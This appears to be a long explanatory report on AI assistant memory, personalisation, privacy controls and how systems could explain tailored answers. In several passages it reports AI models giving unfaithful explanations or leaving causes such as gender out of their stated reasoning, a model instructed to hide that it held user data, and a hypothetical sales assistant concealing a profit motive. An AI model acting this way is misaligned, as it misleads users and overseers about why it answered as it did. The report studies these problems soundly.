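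The evidence so far gives little support to the fear that a few demographic facts make a chatbot far more persuasive, but the worry about companions remains mostly untested. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation, and most of the others used a single message. Six facts from a questionnaire are very different from what a user might confide to a companion over a year, and none of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot leaves something out of its advice to a person who trusts it.

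The chatbot's goal probably matters more than how much it has stored about the user. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing a chatbot to promote certain titles had a large effect in a single session on people who had no prior relationship with it. A companion given the same instruction would also have the user's trust.

### Long use and younger users

Some people keep a companion for much longer than five days or four weeks. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended, a year later, to use them more for companionship and tell them more. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

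The links were weak. On a scale where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship, the link between continued engagement and time spent with people in person was −0.14 to −0.17. In-person contact accounted for only about −0.02 of the link between engagement and wellbeing. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey, and those who did may not be representative. That survey also measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who were losing touch with friends may equally have turned to chatbots. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but it would have to last much longer than existing trials.

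Short trials are also poor at detecting rare harm. The three groups in the DeepMind trial had about 330 people each. Even if nobody in a group came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence), or 9,000 people among a million users. Researchers also monitor their participants and end the trial on a fixed date, while someone in a crisis may talk to a companion all night with nobody checking on them.

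The trials of closeness and attachment enrolled only adults, although teenagers use these products heavily. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Teenagers are still learning how friendships work, so results from adults may not apply to them. The FTC opened its inquiry partly because children and teenagers may come to trust chatbots and form relationships with them. Legislators have also begun to pass laws on companion chatbots. An ethics board would probably not let researchers randomly assign 14-year-olds to a chatbot designed to deepen attachment, so much of the evidence about teenagers will have to come from following those who already use companion chatbots.

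## What can users see and change today?

Most large assistants now let users see at least part of what is stored about them. Gemini, Claude and Meta AI each have a page where users can read remembered details and delete any that are wrong. But the companies keep these details in several places, and deleting a detail from one place may leave a copy in another.

The table compares the controls for personal accounts. It draws on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026; Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood in November; and Meta help pages, as they stood in March and June. Meta may have changed its pages since then.

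| | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Memory summary, for eligible users | List of topics in memory | List of remembered details |
| Edit | Yes, including by asking in a chat | Yes, including by asking in a chat | By deleting a detail and stating a new one |
| Delete | Single details, single chats or all chats | Single topics, single chats or the whole memory | Single details or all chats |
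| Switch off | Separate switches for memory and for saving chats | Pause or reset memory, or switch it off for one chat | For one conversation, with Incognito Chat |
| Temporary chats | Kept for 72 hours | Kept for 30 days by default | Not saved |
| Export | Yes | Yes, including memories | Yes |
| Training and ads | Trains on saved chats, doesn't use chats for ads | Doesn't train on incognito chats | Uses chats to improve its AI and, in most regions, to choose ads |

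When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, users could read a list of saved memories and delete any of them. They could also stop ChatGPT from drawing on their past chats, but they could not see a list of what it had drawn from them. OpenAI upgraded the feature again in June 2026, so these controls may have changed. ChatGPT has a separate switch for ad personalisation.

### What each switch affects

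Settings that sound alike can have different effects. In Claude, a user can switch memory off for one chat or open an incognito chat. Claude saves no memories from either, but a chat with memory off stays in the user's history, where Claude can find it later when it searches past chats. The user has to choose before sending the first message, so someone who starts by asking for a recipe and ends up talking about their divorce can't switch memory off halfway through.

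Temporary chats are not necessarily secret. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, incognito chats are kept for 30 days by default, and the owner of a workplace account can export those of its members. Google doesn't train its models on temporary chats, but human reviewers may still read them for safety reasons.

Meta makes a stronger promise about Incognito Chat, which it launched in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says the system processes messages in a secure environment that even Meta can't access. Users largely have to trust Meta on this, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that questions about verification remain.

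Gemini's main privacy setting, Keep Activity, also controls features that have little to do with privacy. If a user turns it off, Google stops adding new chats to their saved activity and stops training on them, unless the user sends feedback. But Gemini then loses access to Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps and Photos, according to a Google help page from July 2026. If Tom wants Gemini to plan his runs around his calendar, he has to let Google save his chats and train on them.

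The companies also treat sensitive information differently. By default, Claude doesn't store topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can opt in. It never stores some details, including government ID numbers and criminal history. Gemini may use sensitive details from past chats whenever its memory setting is on. Claude's default is better for privacy, but unless Tom opts in, Claude won't save the fact that he takes warfarin. If he asks about his knee a month later and forgets to mention the warfarin again, Claude could suggest ibuprofen.

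### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (February 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. Users had requested the other 4%, an average of about one entry each.

Of the memory entries, 52% contained psychological insights about the user and 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it. That definition covers any information about an identifiable person, which could include nearly everything in a memory list, so the 28% probably includes only the more obvious kinds.

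The researchers could trace 84% of the entries to what the user had said. This is fairly reassuring, although about four entries per person had a weaker basis. An entry can also reflect a user's words and still be wrong, like the "dislikes parrots" note in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

The entries came from real accounts, which makes them better evidence than simulated chats, but 80 people is a small sample. If all the entries were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 84% figure would be 1.6 percentage points. Entries from the same person probably resemble each other, though, and if each person's entries were all alike, the margin would be about 8 points. People willing to share their memories with researchers may also use ChatGPT differently from everyone else, which neither margin takes into account.

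A list of saved entries also can't show which facts ChatGPT should have saved but didn't, or how much any entry changed its answers. The study came out before the June 2026 upgrade, so the proportions may be different now.

### Gemini's Memory summary and what it leaves out

In November 2026, Google began rolling out Memory summary, a page that collects what Gemini has learned from a user's past chats. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete* (2026) reports that it was available at first only in English, to people in the United States with a paid Google AI plan. Users can correct the summary in plain language, for example by telling Gemini to drop an old phone number, and can see earlier changes in a history view. Before this, some users had complained on Google's developer forum that they couldn't edit or delete individual memories.

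Google describes the summary as showing what Gemini "understands about you", but Gemini's answers can also depend on the user's saved instructions, the past chats themselves, emails and files from connected apps, and location. Gemini estimates location from the user's internet address or takes it from the home and work addresses in their Google account. Someone could check every line of the summary and still not realise that an old email had affected an answer.

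A summary also leaves out most of what the user said. If Gemini condenses a year of chats into one page, it can still refer to details in the chats that the page omits. Deleting a line such as "anxious about health" from the summary may not help for long if the chats that led to it are still available.

Meta AI's list of remembered details is similarly incomplete, because Meta also personalises answers using people's age, gender and interests, which it works out partly from the posts and ads they look at on its other services. Claude's page lists everything in its memory, but on paid plans Claude can also search old chats, which users control with a separate switch. None of these pages can list what a model guesses about the user, such as their age or education, from the wording of the current message.

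Some products mark answers that used stored information. Gemini usually lists "Your saved info" among an answer's sources, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that this label is sometimes wrong. When Claude finds something by searching past chats, it links to the original conversation.

### Following one deleted chat

Suppose Tom told his assistant in a single chat that he takes warfarin and has had chest pain, and he now deletes that chat.

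If Tom deletes the chat in Gemini, Google aims to remove it from view immediately and then starts deleting it from its storage systems. Large online services also keep backups, which usually take longer to delete. According to Google, deleting a chat also stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers. Tom should still check his Memory summary for warfarin, because he may have mentioned it in another chat.

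Other copies can last much longer. If a human reviewer has seen the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, separate from Tom's account, and deleting the original doesn't remove it. If Tom shared the chat through a public link, he has to delete the link as well. Any connected app that received information from the chat keeps it under its own policy. If Google has already trained a model on the chat, deleting the chat won't undo the training.

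Deleting the source can also take time to work. If Tom had mentioned warfarin in an email and then deleted the email, Gemini might keep using the information for several days.

Claude stores the chat and the memory separately. If Tom has allowed it to store health topics, deleting the chat leaves the note about warfarin in memory, so he has to delete that too. If he deletes only the note, Claude may still find the chat by searching. Anthropic says users can delete individual memories while memory is on, so Tom should delete the note before he pauses memory.

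Meta warns that Meta AI, too, may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has talked about it recently.

Tom could then open a new chat and ask what the assistant remembers about him. If it mentions warfarin, he has missed a copy. If it doesn't, that's weaker evidence that no copy remains, because the assistant may not have retrieved everything it could use.

Most people never delete their chats one by one, so automatic deletion matters more for them. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never.

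Switching assistants creates more copies of a user's data. A March 2026 entry in Google's *Release Notes* describes an import tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant. The old assistant writes a summary, which the user then copies into Gemini. Any mistakes in the summary are copied too, and the old assistant's company still has the original chats until the user deletes them.

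### When a companion's owner goes bankrupt

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, the service will keep running and users' data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

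For someone like Maya, such a sale would give months of personal conversations to a company she didn't choose. The buyer has a reason to want them, since a companion that has lost its history is less useful to people attached to it. Maya may want the new owner to keep the chats for the same reason, but she would then have to trust the company not to use them for anything else.

Excluding under-18s protects the most vulnerable group, but if the exclusion depends on a user's current age, it won't cover what a 19-year-old wrote at 16.

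The controls inside a companion app are little help to users when the company that holds their records is sold. A memory page lets users decide what the companion uses in its answers, but not who owns the company. They can delete their chats before a sale, but this works only if the company also deletes its backups and any notes it made from the chats.

### Do people use the settings, and do they work?

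Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that, on most platforms, at most a few percent of users used controls over ranking, such as "see less" buttons. That figure excludes choosing whom to follow.

Many people don't know the controls exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, and 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it, 83% had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations. Making such a button easier to find might do more good than adding another one.

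Studies disagree about how well YouTube's buttons worked. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a test with 22,722 volunteers for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When they clicked it, the extension pressed a randomly assigned one of YouTube's own buttons in the background. The researchers then measured how often YouTube still recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

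The most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, according to Mozilla. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. Mozilla may therefore have counted as failures some videos that YouTube never meant the buttons to block.

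Liu and colleagues got a far better result for "Not interested". Their programs posed as users, watched 40 videos on a topic such as right-wing politics, and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" repeatedly removed 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. But none of the methods they tried significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations beside a video while it played.

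Both results could be right. The programs kept clicking and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have watched more videos like the ones they rejected. A control that works for a very persistent user on one page may do little for everyone else.

YouTube users can see when an unwanted video comes back. A chatbot user who deletes the note "prefers brief answers" can check that the note has gone, but not whether the assistant is still leaving things out. Researchers could test this much as Mozilla did, by mentioning the same invented preference from many accounts and then deleting the note, the chat, both or neither, chosen at random for each account. They would then ask questions where the preference matters. If accounts with both deleted still got different answers from accounts that had never mentioned the preference, deletion would not have worked fully.

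Perhaps few chatbot users change their settings either. The 80 people in the ChatGPT memory study had asked it to save only about one memory each. If most people leave the settings alone, the companies' defaults matter more than the options in the menus. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, except for sensitive topics. Google saves adults' Gemini chats by default, but Gemini can't use their Gmail or Photos to personalise answers until they turn this on, according to Google.

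Meta gives users less choice about advertising. When Meta announced that it would use AI chats to choose ads, MacRumors (2025) reported that people could limit ads on particular topics but could not opt out, so the only way to keep their conversations out of the ad system was not to use Meta AI. Incognito Chat may since have given them another way, if Meta really can't read those messages.

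## How could a system show why a user got this answer?

A memory page can list what an assistant has stored, but it doesn't show which notes led to a particular answer, such as the advice that Tom should take two weeks off running.

Users seem to want to see how an assistant's memories of them affect its answers. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Li (2025) interviewed 18 people, who often didn't fully understand how chatbot memory worked. They wanted to review and delete memories, but also to see how the assistant used them and what it had inferred.

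### What an explanation should disclose

A full explanation of Tom's answer would have five parts, and each of them is testable.

| The system should disclose | What Tom might read | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| What it has stored | "58, training for a first marathon, has asked about chest pain" | Mention an unusual fact, check whether the memory page lists it, then delete it and ask about it again |
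| What it has inferred | "Anxious about his health" | Ask which messages led to the inference, correct it, and see whether later answers change |
| What it used for this answer | His age and the inference about anxiety | Remove one item, ask again and compare |
| What changed or went missing as a result | Two weeks off running instead of a strengthening plan | Compare with unpersonalised answers |
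| Whose goal the answer served | No sponsor, but training rewarded answers that people rated highly | Keep Tom's needs the same and change what the company stands to gain |

Comparing answers takes several tries with each version, as in the audit of advice about knee surgery.

### Testing what a system has stored and inferred

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what five real products store. The researchers created accounts for two invented people in June and July 2026 and worked 83 kinds of personal fact into ordinary conversations. They chose unusual details that an assistant was unlikely to guess. The table shows the percentage of the 83 that each method revealed, with saved memory switched on and chat history off.

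| Assistant | Memory page | Asking "What do you remember about me?" | Asking about each fact separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 | 31 | 71 |
| Gemini | 0 | 17 | 30 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18 | 35 |
| Claude | 25 | 6 | 25 |
| Replika | 39 | 42 | 48 |

On average, the memory pages showed 21 percentage points less than the separate questions revealed. Claude's page had no gap. Gemini's zero may be out of date because Google has begun adding its Memory summary. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT's summary can omit details.

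Some facts also came back after the researchers had deleted everything. When they asked directly, ChatGPT still disclosed facts at a rate of 26.7%, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4% and Claude 0.6%. Gemini disclosed none, though it revealed a few in response to indirect questions. OpenAI says it can take up to 30 days to remove what ChatGPT has drawn from past chats, so a fair test would ask again a month later. The test also used only two invented people, which is a small basis for comparing products.

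Inferences are harder to check than stored facts. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, makes inferences about them and links each one to the messages it was based on. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences and judged 77% accurate. The links helped expose mistakes. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them.

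Most reactions were curious rather than alarmed, but 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 out of 5 for inferences that people found intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those they found intrusive but expected. If that difference comes from the surprise itself, a company could make people more comfortable by showing them its inferences often, without using fewer of them.

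The tool shows what a model could infer from someone's chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT has inferred. It could show Tom that his questions make him look anxious, but not that his assistant had treated him as anxious.

### Whose goal did the answer serve?

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) repeats an example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. A car dealership's AI assistant chats with a buyer and works out how much they are ready to spend. It could truthfully explain that it recommended a large car because the buyer has three children, without mentioning that it also picked the most expensive one the buyer would accept.

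To test whether a car dealer's assistant favours the dealer's profit, an auditor would keep the buyer's messages the same and change the profit listed for each car in the assistant's instructions. If the recommendations shifted towards the cars with higher listed profits, they served the dealer. The buyer can't run this test because it requires changing those instructions. Goals built in by training are harder to test because an auditor would need two versions of the model that differ only in what their training rewarded.

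Users care about how an inference will be used. Monteiro and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be with different uses of each inference. The average was 3.75 out of 5 for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. A notice that reads only "we inferred your income" omits the intended use, which many people would want to know.

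### Why not just ask the chatbot?

A user can ask a chatbot "Why did you tell me that?", but the company may have told it not to answer fully. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model to tailor its replies using a summary of past conversations or a survey, and not to state directly that it had this information. A commercial system prompt could contain the same instruction.

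Even without such an instruction, the explanation is new text and may not match the calculation behind the first answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well the two match. They reasoned that a true explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

They gave a model a short description of, say, a patient, and asked it to predict whether the patient had heart disease and to explain its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about another patient who differed in one or two details. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

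> score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contain real information. These explanations also helped the second model more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger.

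That last result suggests that language models have some access to the processes that generate their outputs, contrary to the claim in the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that they have none. But 5–15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions, and the figure was about 6–9% for the larger models.

GPT-5.2 gave one of these misleading explanations in a dilemma about a car. Driving straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive straight, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

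Models can also leave a cause out of their written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three kinds of decision, such as hiring, by changing details of the input and checking the reasoning. Gender, race, English proficiency and the formality of someone's writing all shifted decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Users reveal several of these things without meaning to, so a personalised assistant especially ought to disclose when they affect an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar omissions without planting clues for the model to leave out.

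A model can also mention a piece of information without reporting whether it changed the answer. In October 2026, *Did the Model Use That?* tested eleven leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by adding information to a question and asking them what had influenced their answer. Some responses mentioned a suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without stating whether it had affected the result. The study also found that training models on comparisons with and without the added information makes them better at reporting what they used.

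A model's reports about how it makes decisions may lag behind its behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make a particular kind of decision and found that they could do so much earlier in training than they could describe how they did it. Encouragingly, they learned to describe it without any training in self-description. But a company that trains a new form of personalisation into its assistant shouldn't assume that the assistant can already describe it.

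Tom should therefore treat the chatbot's explanation as a suggestion to test. If the explanation is that his age led to the advice about rest, he can ask again in a chat that doesn't include his age.

### A dashboard for the model's guesses

Researchers at Harvard tried to bypass a chatbot's account of itself by reading its activations. Weaver traces the project to 2023, when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a smart work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. She and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal estimate of a user's gender.

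Yida Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, looked for such estimates in Llama 2 13B and built a dashboard called TalkTuner to display them in 2024. It is the system behind the Hawaii example, and it works like this:

1. The researchers collected synthetic conversations in which language models played users of a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.
2. They ran each conversation through Llama 2, added a prompt asking about the user, and recorded the activations.
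3. They trained a probe for each category, such as "older adult", to recognise it from the activations.
4. During a real chat, the dashboard shows the probes' readings after each turn, with a confidence level.
5. If a user changes a reading, the system adjusts the activations to match and writes the answer again.

Each probe computes

> p = σ(θ·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x))

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and p is the estimated probability that the user belongs to the category. To steer the model, the system adds N × θ to the activations, where N sets the strength.

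Suppose the weights and activations are lists of two numbers, with weights of (1.2, −0.5) for "older adult" and activations of (1, 0.4). Then θ·x is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and the dashboard shows 73%. If the user turns the estimate up and N is 2, the activations become (3.4, −0.6), θ·x becomes 4.38 and the reading rises to 99%. When the same weights are used both to read the estimate and to steer the model, turning the estimate up always raises the reading, so only the model's answers can show whether steering works.

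Chen's *Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that the probes that were best at reading user attributes weren't the best at steering the model's answers. The team therefore trained a second set for steering, using activations from the end of the user's message. In tests on 30 questions per attribute, steering with these probes changed the answer as intended 93–100% of the time. With so few questions, the true rate behind a score of 93% could be as low as 78%. The answers also changed gradually, with the model recommending more and more expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers turned up "upper class".

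Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, it correctly identified their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the 94–98% that the reading probes achieved on synthetic conversations. Eight participants were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate, seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again.

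The dashboard also helped participants notice stereotyped behaviour, such as less detailed answers for women, and this often lowered their trust in the chatbot. That may be a good outcome if they had trusted it more than it deserved. One participant pointed out that correcting the dashboard's reading could be uncomfortable for someone with little money, who would have to mark themselves as having low socioeconomic status.

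### Is the probe reading a user model or just the words?

*How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) challenged the evidence that these probes had found an internal user model. The study trained simple classifiers to predict the same attributes from the wording of the conversations, without using Llama 2's activations. The classifiers did almost as well as the probes, and slightly better on education.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the reading probe | Accuracy from wording alone |
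|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The steering probes all gave worse predictions than the wording of the role-played users' messages. Those messages alone were enough to make the predictions.

Suppose a user mentions grandchildren and a pension. A program that counts words can classify this person as probably old. Llama 2's activations must also contain information about those words, because the model uses them to reply. A probe could detect that information and score 98% even if the model had never combined it into an estimate of age. We would see high accuracy with or without a user model, so it is poor evidence that one exists, though it doesn't rule one out.

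The objection doesn't refute the steering results. In those tests, the conversation stayed the same and only the activations changed, so differences in wording can't explain why the answers changed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) also distinguishes predictive from causal evidence, in a study of AI agents. Its probes predicted almost perfectly whether an agent would ask a question or act, but for one family of models the content of the prompt predicted this nearly as well. The paper concludes that the findings that matter are those that hold up in a causal test.

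Steering shows that a direction in the activations can influence answers, but not that it did so in an ordinary chat. Adding "upper class" might push the model towards expensive things in general, without changing any estimate of who the user is. A better test would remove the direction during a normal conversation, see whether the answer changed, and compare that with the effect of removing random directions. If removing "older adult" from Tom's chat brought back the strengthening plan, the dashboard would have shown part of the reason for his answer.

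Weaver describes a 2025 workshop on the dashboard where participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight and that interfaces can hide complexity by simplifying it. Tom's case shows the second problem. The dashboard covers four attributes, and "anxious" isn't one of them, so he might correct all four readings and think he had dealt with all the model's assumptions about him.

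### Showing the unpersonalised answer as well

A system could show more directly what personalisation changed by putting the unpersonalised answer next to the personalised one. Some products come close. Google says users can regenerate a Gemini answer without personalisation, and ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat, though users must choose it before the conversation starts.

Users might often choose the unpersonalised version. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer written with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and judged the two about the same in the rest. When the researchers pushed the models to use memories more, people preferred the answer without them in 49.3% of comparisons. With the GPT and Claude models, people chose the answer with memories more often than the one without, while with Gemini they more often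 chose the one without. The study favoured pairs of answers that differed substantially, so it doesn't show how often memory makes an everyday answer worse. But it suggests that a company can't safely assume which version a user will want.

To allow for chance, a system could write five answers with the user's profile and five without it in the background, and report only large differences, such as "strengthening plan: 1 of 5 with your profile, 5 of 5 without". If the profile made no difference and six of the ten answers mentioned the plan, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, so this makes sense only on request or for important questions.

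The comparison also can't reveal anything that affects both versions. If the model's training favours soothing answers, or a sponsor pays for a recommendation, both versions will have the same bias, and Tom may take their agreement as a good sign.

### Logging which memories the system used

A stored memory may or may not be included in the prompt, and even if it is, it may not change the answer. A retrieval log records exactly which memories were included. ChatGPT shows users a similar list, called Sources, under some answers. It can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails, but OpenAI says it may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

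VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* describes these sources as the model's own report of its context, separate from the retrieval logs that businesses keep, and warns that the two may not match. If so, the list of sources has some of the same weaknesses as asking the chatbot why it gave an answer.

To show which memories mattered, a system has to compare answers with and without each one, because even a perfect log wouldn't show this. In *ConMem* (2026), an auditing program receives two such answers and checks whether the memory materially changed the result. It then labels the effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The risky category includes memories that were stretched too far or attributed to the wrong source in the answer.

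Removing one memory at a time can miss a cause. Suppose Tom's prompt contains "anxious about health" and "has asked about chest pain three times", and either is enough to make the model cautious. The answer changes only when both are removed, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Testing every combination of five memories takes 32 versions of the prompt, or 320 answers if each version is run ten times. A practical system would remove related memories as a group.

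Controls attached to a log can also appear to do more than they actually do. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to something but doesn't delete its source. Tom might stop seeing his chest pain mentioned and assume that the assistant no longer has the information.

### Profiles that users write or correct

If Tom writes his own profile and switches off everything else, he knows what the assistant has been told about him. He still has to keep the profile up to date, and the model can still guess things about him from his questions.

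MyScholarQA, a research tool built by Balepur and colleagues, drafts the user's profile, which can save them some work, and cites passages from the chosen papers for each statement about them. It also highlights the parts of its reports that follow from suggestions the user approved, using a different colour for each suggestion. One person in the pilot said this made the tailored parts much easier to spot.

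Paid participants in the main study spent about 45 minutes reviewing their profiles, and one spent the whole 90-minute interview doing so. A slider like the one Bo and colleagues tested takes seconds to use, but it covers only one preference at a time.

Some participants also trusted the highlights too much. When the tool highlighted nothing for a suggestion, they assumed the report had no such content, although the tool may have missed it. Even accurate highlights cannot mark a sentence that personalisation removed.

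### Warnings before a sensitive inference

A system could also intervene before the assistant learns something. MemoAnalyzer, a prototype described in *Ghost of the past* (2024), uses a language model to read what someone has typed along with their stored memories. It lists the private information these reveal, with a confidence level and a sensitivity rating for each item.

Attribution Shield, a tool from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), the study of 80 ChatGPT users' memories, also rewrites the user's question. If Tom types "I take warfarin, can I have ibuprofen for my knee?", the tool could suggest "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?", which gets the same warning without saying who takes the drug. The researchers report that over 94% of rewritten questions prevented an assistant from attributing sensitive information to the user, while keeping the meaning close to the original. But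 they tested only about 36 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. If 34 of the 36 succeeded, the true rate could be as low as 81%.

A tool like this has to predict what the assistant would store. The same researchers trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, but the entries these models produced were only about 60% similar to the real ones. The tool would therefore give some unnecessary warnings and miss some risky messages.

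Removing the obvious words may not be enough either. *InferPriv* (2026) removed the names of sensitive conditions from stored memories but left the surrounding details, and the assistant's replies still revealed enough that someone could infer the condition. A shield that works has the same drawback for Tom as Claude's default of not saving health topics.

### What each design costs and who must cooperate

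| Design | Effort for the user | Privacy cost | False reassurance | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of internal estimates | Low to read, more to correct | Puts sensitive guesses on screen and creates a record others might want | Shows only the attributes someone trained a probe for | The provider, unless the model is open |
| Unpersonalised answer alongside | Reading two answers | Little, as it needs no new data | Hides any bias that both answers share | The provider for a button, though users can compare by hand |
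| Log of memories used | Low | The log is itself a record of personal data | A listed memory may not have mattered, and an unlisted one may have | The provider, with an outside check that the log is complete |
| Profile the user writes or corrects | High | Low if the user chooses what to include | The model may still guess things that are not in the profile | The provider must switch off other sources |
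| Warning or rewritten question | An extra decision before sending | Another program reads the message, though it could run on the user's own device | Misses some inferences | Nobody, if it runs as a separate tool |

Outsiders can learn a good deal without the provider's help. Jarin and colleagues needed only test accounts to compare memory pages with what the assistants revealed. Researchers could use similar accounts to compare answers with and without a memory. But they can't see the retrieval log, the system prompt or what training rewarded, so they can more easily show that an answer changed than explain why.

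An auditor with access to the system could check whether a list such as ChatGPT's Sources is complete. She would pick answers at random, get the retrieval log for each, and rerun the question with groups of memories removed to find any that affected the answer but weren't listed. If the list missed an influential memory in one answer in ten, a sample of 30 answers would include at least one such case 96% of the time. She could use invented accounts or volunteers' chats to avoid exposing anyone else's conversations.

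## Who should limit personalisation, and what does the law require?

Better explanations would help Tom see why he got an answer, but somebody still has to decide what an assistant may do with its guesses about him. Some people would leave that to users. Others want society to set limits and let users choose within them, or want certain kinds of personalisation switched off until a user asks for them.

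### Leaving it to the user

Even an unpersonalised answer is shaped by a company's instructions and its raters' tastes, so it isn't neutral. In a June 2026 paper, Gârbacea argues that this is the main reason to personalise. If most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a student who needs the grant is less likely to be told about it. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict tailoring has to justify the restriction, because it returns the decision to the majority or the company. The user also knows more about their own life than either of them, and has to live with the results.

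One objection to Gârbacea's position is that a system that adapts closely to Tom could learn how to manipulate him. A defender can reply that a model doesn't need a profile to do that. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments support this reply, since an instruction to persuade moved opinions far more than personalisation did. A ban on profiles would therefore leave most of the persuasion in place, and a rule about the assistant's goal would reduce it more. But those experiments covered political conversations with strangers, so they don't show that personalisation would have as little effect when a companion has a year of someone's confidences.

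Another objection is that people will end up in filter bubbles. The defender can reply that the YouTube experiments found only weak evidence for bubbles, and that anyone who wants opposing views can ask for them. This reply works when a user has requested a particular viewpoint, but not when the system has inferred one, as in Jain and Park's study. In that case, someone who asks how rent caps work doesn't know that half the argument is missing, so they have no reason to ask for it.

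### Setting outer bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. Governments would set restrictions that companies and users could not remove, companies would add their own, and users would adapt the assistant within both. For example, a law might forbid manipulation and a company might stop its assistant from claiming to be in love with anyone, but a user could still choose blunt or gentle answers.

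The main argument for limits is that personalisation affects people who never agreed to it. If an assistant tells a man that he was right to shout at his sister, some of the harm falls on her. If it gives millions of voters only the arguments they already like, the election result affects everyone. Limits can also make individual choice more useful, because users can share more with an assistant if they know that the company can't legally use what they share against them.

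But a legislature pools people's preferences too. A majority that disapproves of contraception could forbid assistants to give tailored advice about it, depriving the people who need that advice most. This is a reason to keep the fixed limits few and aim them at serious harm rather than matters of taste.

### Keeping some features off by default

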